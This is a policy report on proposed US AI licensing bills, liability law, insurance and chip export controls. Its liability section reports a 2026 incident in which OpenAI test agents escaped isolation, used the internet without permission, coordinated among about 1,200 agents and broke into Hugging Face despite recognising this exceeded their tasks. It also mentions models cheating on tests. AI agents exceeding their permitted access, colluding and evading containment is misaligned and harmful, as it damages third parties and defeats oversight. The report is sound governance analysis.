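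The definition of a covered model matters more in a licensing law than in a disclosure law. If the definition includes a harmless model, people may wait months for a useful product, and if it leaves out a dangerous one, officials have no chance to refuse it a licence.

### How the rival bills differ

The table shows the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026. None was law.

| Proposal | Status | What a developer would have to do | How the government could stop a model |
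|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff announced it on 3 December | Get approval before release, after tests by independent verifiers | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Let government evaluators test models before internal use and release, and meet government safety standards | Block a release or issue an emergency order to halt |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committee since 23 July | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and admit licensed verifiers | Use an emergency power |
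| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Published in November | Submit to independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before Congress since July | Keep the ability to shut down covered systems | Rely on the required shutdown mechanism |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework of 1 October, not yet a bill | Hold a federal charter and get approval before releasing high-risk systems | Refuse the charter or the approval |

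Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs's office announced their outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three main bills. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and do the testing themselves. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would allow limits on the rate of AI progress.

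The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Officials would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. Until then, they would have to rely on emergency orders, and without evaluators inside the company, they might not learn of an emergency until it was public.

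The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so the two members split it into separate bills. The June draft already allowed a state or federal attorney general to ask a court to block a product's release if a verifier found it too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill. This is close to the reverse of a licence, because the developer could proceed unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

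The July version of the FRONTIER Act added an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, still calls the bill a "visibility bill at heart", because officials would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. The bill would create a public register of the larger frontier developers and require them to tell the Commerce Department who owns them. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident would not require that anyone had been harmed. Officials would therefore be more likely to hear of an escaped AI agent under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53, which generally requires a report only after a death or injury.

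Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives more detail on how the July version would work. Officials would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model counts as substantial. The minimum requirements could rule out some of the vague promises that SB 53 allows. But officials might require every framework to state a threshold for catastrophic risk without limiting how high a developer may set it.

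The July version would also let officials raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine whom the law covers. Officials could use this power to exempt companies if training with 10^26 operations became common, but not to cover a dangerous model trained with less. The spending threshold fills one gap in SB 53, which puts its main duties only on companies with large revenues. The LessWrong analysis gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion whose website had about 320 words.

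LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version by 4 December, although the two were still talking. The revised version gives the government more power to stop a model and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Either change could make Republican support harder to keep.

The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. It would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down covered systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). This could limit the damage if an AI agent escaped from a test, as long as someone noticed and the agent had not copied itself elsewhere. It would do little about a model whose parameters were already on thousands of private computers. The idea has some Republican support. In October, *Democrats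 prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license AI companies as well as their riskiest systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) compares her proposed charters to national bank charters. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. Companies would need fresh approval every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board.

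A charter covers conduct unrelated to a release, such as poor security or a disloyal employee. But ten years between approvals is a very long time in this industry, so oversight would depend mostly on the quarterly certifications and the approval of high-risk systems. Jayapal would also forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and would give seats on its board to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These terms serve aims besides safety and would probably lose her votes among people who want only a safety law. The framework does not define "AI company", so it could apply to a handful of developers or to many thousands of firms.

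### Whether state laws would survive

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has been the main bargaining point in these bills. The June draft would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the preemption. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would have given developers one set of rules for the whole country, but taken away states' power to respond if those rules proved too weak.

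Critics came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. Its section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that these duties were also the core of HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia. They also make up most of what SB 53 requires, and they include the audits that Illinois plans to begin in 2028. In November, Trahan instead proposed to let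 more protective state laws stand. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

A federal minimum of this kind still leaves room for argument about which law is stronger. For example, if a federal law requires reports within 72 hours but covers few incidents, while a state law allows 15 days and covers many, a developer could argue in court that the state law is weaker because its deadline is later. Congress could avoid such disputes by letting states add any duty that developers can meet while also complying with the federal one. Developers would then need a federal licence to release a model, but a state could still hold the model to a stricter standard.

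The White House has also opposed state laws without waiting for Congress. In February 2026, it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it but then died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary.

The threat of preemption had receded by December. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that people in Washington told Wiblin it was "basically off the table" for the rest of the outgoing Congress. Wiblin saw a court challenge as the bigger danger for California. Newsom had by then recommended that the state be able to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and that independent evaluators continuously oversee every major AI company. His recommendations were not yet law, but if the legislature adopts them, California may have stronger powers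 over developers than the federal government does.

### Can officials keep up?

Congress can require developers to get approval without giving officials the means to assess their applications. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious body to assess them. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre, and a later secretary could close an office of that kind. The June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would write the centre into law. This would make it harder to close, but only Congress can give it enough money to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers.

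*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposed framework in which the centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release it if the centre misses a deadline. The think tank concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's ability to keep pace with every frontier release.

A regulator with five teams, each needing two months per model, could evaluate 30 models a year. If developers submitted 40, ten would still be waiting after a year, and the next applicant would wait four months for its evaluation to start. Under a deadline, roughly ten models a year would reach the public without a finished evaluation. A licence would prevent this, but the queue would grow until officials hired more people or lowered their standards. A staff shortage therefore weakens a deadline rule,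 while under a licence it puts pressure on the companies, which have the lobbyists to ask Congress for a bigger regulator or a weaker law.

Supporters of private verifiers believe the market can supply the missing testers. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner also favours them because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competing organisations may well invent tests faster than one government office. But the lack of tests is also a reason for caution about licensing, since neither a private verifier nor an official can certify that a model has passed a test that does not exist. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

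Fees could pay for some of the staff. Jayapal's charter authority would charge them, and a developer with billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford its own evaluation. But fees could make the regulator depend on the companies it supervises. The July FRONTIER Act addresses the same risk among private verifiers by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent.

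Even a well-staffed regulator may be slower than the developers, who can change a model every few weeks. If each change needed a new licence, a developer might have to leave a known security flaw in place while waiting for permission to fix it. A sensible law would require new approval only for substantial changes and let developers make urgent repairs first and report them afterwards. But defining "substantial" can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that officials had still not settled which cyber incidents companies must report under a law Congress passed in 2022.

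Licensing is meant to cause some delay, because rivals who must all wait for approval gain no lead by skipping tests. The delay is harder to defend if foreign developers do not wait, or if the model would have helped doctors in the meantime. Officials could shorten the delay by starting the evaluation during training, so that much of it is complete when the model is ready.

### Who benefits from a licence

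Licences can protect established companies from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million. Anthropic earned that much revenue in a little over five hours, on average, in the first half of 2026. For a start-up that earns $50 million a year, it is 40% of annual revenue. Established companies also know the officials and can offer them jobs, which is one way the regulatory capture Toner and Fist warned about could happen.

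Most of the bills respond by exempting small companies. The June draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not set this condition for ordinary frontier developers. The exemption protects start-ups, but a dangerous model from a small company might need no approval. Jayapal instead makes approval hardest for the largest companies. But a firm can be valued at $1 billion before it sells anything, so some start-ups would need Congress to vote on whether they could operate.

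Schiff welcomed the fact that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". This could mean that they expect to write the rules, or it could equally mean that they want a way out of a race. The specific rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives. A large developer that wants strict tests for itself and an exemption for small rivals is probably not trying to shut them out, but it may be if it wants everybody to need an expensive licence.

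### Harm before release

A licence to release a model does not cover what the developer does with it beforehand. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in. Developers also use unreleased models to write their own software, and a foreign government could steal one before the public knew it existed. A strict release licence might increase these risks by encouraging developers to keep their most capable models in-house, where they can profit from them without approval.

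The SAFE AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring tests before internal deployment. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September had asked for the same thing. The outline for a law that Amodei published on 30 November would require a risk assessment earlier, before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a law that requires more testing could lead to more accidents of this kind unless it also governs how developers run the tests. Government evaluators inside the company might notice that a test environment had an open connection to the internet, and a working kill switch would help if they noticed too late. Jayapal proposes that high-risk systems be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities. A company in a hurry would then no longer run the riskiest tests, but keeping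 copies of the most dangerous models in one place would make it an attractive target for thieves.

Officials could also license particular activities, such as training above a certain scale or letting agents attack computer systems in a test. This would involve officials at the point where the danger starts. But a licence granted before training would have to depend mainly on the developer's security, staff and past conduct, because there would be no test results yet.

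### Prospects in Congress

Any of these bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules for businesses.

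*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry and encourages "self-policing". His administration's own measures have been mostly voluntary. The first was an executive order in June, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes as a voluntary system of evaluation and early access. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. On 4 December, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, and the MONITOR Act had none.

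## Liability: the Hugging Face breach

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer without waiting for Congress to pass a law or for officials to test a model. They can sue a small company as easily as a large one, and they have to prove what the model did, which is usually easier than proving what it might do. But a court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how such a claim might work.

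### What a court would need to know

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the research model did most of the damage.

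They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a customer's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents using the internet without permission. More followed:

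| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity, then evidence that the agents had attacked Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

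OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, did not try to confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings, so the evidence about what staff knew comes from OpenAI. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand OpenAI's internal messages and question its employees under oath.

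### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, and that the carelessness caused a type of loss for which courts award damages. It would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant harm, which matters because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement would do more to weaken a claim under the federal anti-hacking law, which generally requires intentional access.

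US courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the hacking tests switched off for another two weeks in July would have cost OpenAI $20 million, and that the company should have foreseen a 10% chance of a $500 million break-in. The expected harm is $50 million, more than the cost of waiting, so restarting the tests would be careless by this standard. In a real case, each side would bring experts to argue about the figures.

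Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after learning that agents had taken over one of its own systems. It could also have removed the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the main hacking test, that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. But it worked this out only after the attack, and the court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have checked beforehand.

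OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown security flaws, and that it had fixed the ones it knew about. It calls the breach the first known attack of its kind. But the law does not usually require a defendant to foresee the exact way harm will happen. In a paper summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, similarly argues that an AI developer that cannot predict every output is still responsible for known kinds of failure. In its own report, OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively.

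OpenAI could also argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. This defence would help but might not be enough. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. Negligence law can therefore cover a risk that a whole industry accepts, which SB 53 mostly cannot.

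Hugging Face's biggest difficulty may be the type of loss it suffered. It had to investigate the attack, replace credentials and repair its systems, and it may have lost customers. Many courts refuse damages in negligence for financial losses if nobody was injured and no property was damaged, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any award because the agents got in partly by using passwords that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet.

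### Product liability

According to the Center for AI Safety, someone harmed by a product sold in the United States can generally sue the company that sold it. The claimant must show that a defect in the product caused the harm. But OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone, and it was running GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers get. A court might well decide that Hugging Face was harmed by a dangerous test rather than a defective product, which would make the case a matter for negligence law.

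The law is unsettled even for AI systems on sale. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says courts have applied product liability inconsistently to software because the rules were developed for physical goods. Its model state bill on product liability would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. To decide whether an AI model was defective, courts would consider how humans could control it, the developer's safety and security procedures, and the testing before release.

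Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal version, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that the act would define AI systems as products and let victims sue over a defective design if they could prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. As evidence of such an alternative, Hugging Face could cite a later test in which OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around it. OpenAI would probably answer that it cannot measure a model's full ability with all the usual restrictions in place.

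The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, so in principle it could cover the breach. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would better cover the type of loss because, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would let victims claim for financial harm and damage to their reputation. They would not need to prove that a better design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".

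### Strict liability and the SAFE AI Act

Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. To extend it to the testing of AI hackers, Hugging Face would generally have to show that the activity is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Its lawyers would weaken this argument if they also claimed that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by heeding the warnings, because that would suggest reasonable care is enough.

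Legislators could settle the question. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft described earlier, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This describes the breach almost exactly, since Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI says it did not intend the attack. The clause would make the biggest difference if it applied no matter how careful the developer had been. If courts read it as requiring proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would still have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done on 7 July.

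The word "unintended" could also leave a large gap. If a criminal asks a model to break into a hospital's computers and it does, a developer could argue that the clause does not apply because the user intended the action. Victims of misuse might then have to rely on negligence law. But a state could fill the gap, since the act would leave stronger state laws in place.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also written a model state bill that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. According to the institute's summary, the bill would let victims bring class actions, prevent developers from using contracts to make victims waive their rights, and preserve existing claims. Because it covers only catastrophes, it would probably not have helped Hugging Face. In October, Representative Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties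 to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that published both could carelessly cause a disaster and owe the victims nothing.

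Opponents of strict liability say it would discourage innovation. A commentary from LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On this view, a developer whose model does more good than harm should be able to pay the victims and still make a profit. But developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If a model helps discover a cheap medicine, most of the gain goes to patients, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back a model that would benefit society overall.

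Strict liability can also encourage the wrong precautions. In a statement to the Senate, Mackenzie Arnold discussed applying it to developers whose model parameters leak or are stolen. A developer could avoid that liability by publishing the parameters, because public parameters can't be stolen. Arnold suggested letting developers apply for an exemption or limiting the liability to the largest companies. Limiting it to the largest companies would bring back the size thresholds that ordinary liability avoids.

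### Investigations by public authorities

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. In November, California filed the lawsuit described earlier.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of several AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reports that the inquiry concerns the breach, but its scope is wider. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

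To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury. The direct victim here was a company, and OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data. A deception case would be simpler if the FTC found that OpenAI had misled customers about its safety practices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so the most likely result would be an order governing OpenAI's future conduct.

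### When a developer cannot pay

A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend another dollar on safety whenever that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, which is also what society would want. This is the economic case for liability. But as with developers A and B, it works only if the developer can pay in full.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and its developer can pay at most $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 billion. Suppose also that every $4 billion spent on safety halves the chance of the loss. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars and assumes strict liability.

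| Spent on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected bill | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 50 | 54 | 5 | **9** |
| 8 | 0.25% | 25 | 33 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 0.125% | 12.5 | 24.5 | 1.25 | 13.25 |
| 16 | 0.0625% | 6.25 | **22.25** | 0.625 | 16.625 |
| 20 | 0.03125% | 3.125 | 23.125 | 0.3125 | 20.3125 |

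The developer does best by spending $4 billion, a quarter of the $16 billion that would be best for society, which leaves the chance of disaster eight times as high as it should be. A stricter law would not help, because the developer's liability already extends to everything it owns.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care under strict liability and are too willing to engage in risky activities. Negligence can work better for some of them, because a defendant who meets the standard of care owes nothing. If the developer in the example could pay $4 trillion, it would spend $12 billion on care under strict liability. Under negligence, with the standard set at $16 billion, it would spend $16 billion to escape liability. But the court would have to know that $16 billion was the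 right amount, and a developer with only $1 trillion would still spend $4 billion.

A company can also deliberately make the problem worse by moving its riskiest tests to a subsidiary with few assets. A developer's expected bill falls further if victims cannot tell who harmed them. If they identify the developer only half the time, the expected bill is halved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection four days later.

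### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around the limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

If the developer in the example spends nothing on safety, it leaves $90 billion of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the model also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same type. Punitive damages of $450 billion after such an accident would make up the difference, since 20% of 450 is 90. But if the chance of a smaller accident were only 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which is more than the developer has. The proposal therefore depends on enough small accidents happening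 before a large one.

It also depends on the small accidents having the same causes as the large one. A developer facing such damages might train its agents never to break into other companies' computers, without making them less likely to do something worse. The Hugging Face breach is the sort of case Weil has in mind, because hundreds of agents acted outside their instructions and no human directed the attack. But a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and experts disagree enormously about that.

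US constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If Hugging Face lost $50 million, an award of $450 billion would be 9,000 times as much. In 2007, the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. State laws also usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislatures could change that rule, but not the constitutional limits.

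Large awards might also make developers more secretive. OpenAI published evidence that a claimant could use against it and let outside researchers examine what its agents had done. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting such investigations influenced some of its decisions about what to publish. A developer that expected a $450 billion award against it would have far more to lose by being open. Laws requiring incident reports could help if the penalty for hiding an incident were large enough.

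### Insurance

Weil would also require developers of potentially dangerous models to carry liability insurance. An insurer that had to pay for an accident would have a reason to inspect developers' precautions and charge careless companies more. For example, $100 billion of cover against a 1% annual risk would cost at least $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer about $500 million a year. Shavell's analysis supports compulsory cover if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they cannot, insurance may make developers less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents.

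Compulsory insurance would make the most difference with small companies. A start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that, even if it causes a $10 billion accident, but its insurer would stand to lose far more. A $100 billion policy would add relatively little to what a trillion-dollar developer could already pay.

Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times' *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One reason for this reluctance is that many businesses use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once,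 whereas claims for house fires usually arrive at different times.

Some insurers, however, have begun to cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses that lose money when an AI tool performs badly. Insurers can learn about common AI failures from such policies, but they learn little about the chance of a $10 trillion loss. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

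A law could require a smaller amount of cover, perhaps $10 billion, and leave losses above that to the government or the victims. If the law required more cover than insurers were willing to sell, developers could not legally release their models, and insurers would in effect decide who got a licence.

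## Compute controls: chip exports and training thresholds

A government can also limit the chips that developers need to train a model. Chips are much easier to control than software because each one can be in only one place and only a very specialised factory can make more, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

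Large training runs are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in a large run. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days. The chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and most of the chips would have to be close together because they constantly exchange results.

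Governments can use these facts to deny chips to certain developers, to track where chips are and who is using them for large training runs, or to cap the size of runs. The United States has denied chips to China since October 2022 and is starting to track chips, but it has not capped the size of training runs.

### The H200 approvals

The US export rules restrain foreign developers but let American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models of any size, however careless those companies are. Denying chips to Chinese companies might make American developers more careful if it gave them a comfortable lead, but the rules do not require them to use a lead that way, and American companies also race one another. The export controls are still useful evidence of how well officials can enforce a limit on computing power.

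In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had previously refused such sales by default. It now decides case by case if the chip is below two performance limits and the number of chips of that model sold to China is at most half the number sold in the United States.

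Some of these conditions are easy to check. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export, and sales records show how many went where. The Chinese buyer must also stop unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely, which is harder to check because US officials have little chance to inspect a data centre in China. Exporters must certify that their sales will not delay any American order, which protects American developers' supply of chips.

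Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the bureau approved 879,868. Alibaba was allowed to buy 75,000 H200s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days at the speed assumed above. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025.

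None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The New York Times reported on 7 November that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. On 19 November, the chairman of a House committee used a legal power to release the licensing records, including the numbers of chips. Denying chips to China depends on officials continuing to want it, and chips sold while policy is lenient will still work after it tightens.

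### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips. In October 2023, the bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether the ban covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand afterwards became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

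The bureau issued a rule against this in mid-November 2026, effective 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, a hundredth of what Alibaba alone had permission to buy.

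This threshold is high enough for a developer to train a useful model, although WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. A developer could get that much computing from 750 similar chips in about five months, without anyone needing a licence.

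The rule makes exporters find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre operator won't say who is using its chips, the exporter must resolve the doubt before selling, so the operator gains little by withholding this. The duties also continue after the sale. An operator that starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

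A Chinese developer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sharing resources and balancing workloads as a unified whole. This makes evasion harder for an ordinary training run, whose chips must work closely together. It may be less effective against work that is easy to divide, such as having thousands of copies of a model attempt problems and then training the model on the best answers. A company could also hide its involvement by renting through an intermediary, or claim the exemption for systems that only recommend products or content.

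The rule had some immediate effect. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC also paused some shipments to Chinese customers because the rule tightened controls on chips those customers design and have made abroad.

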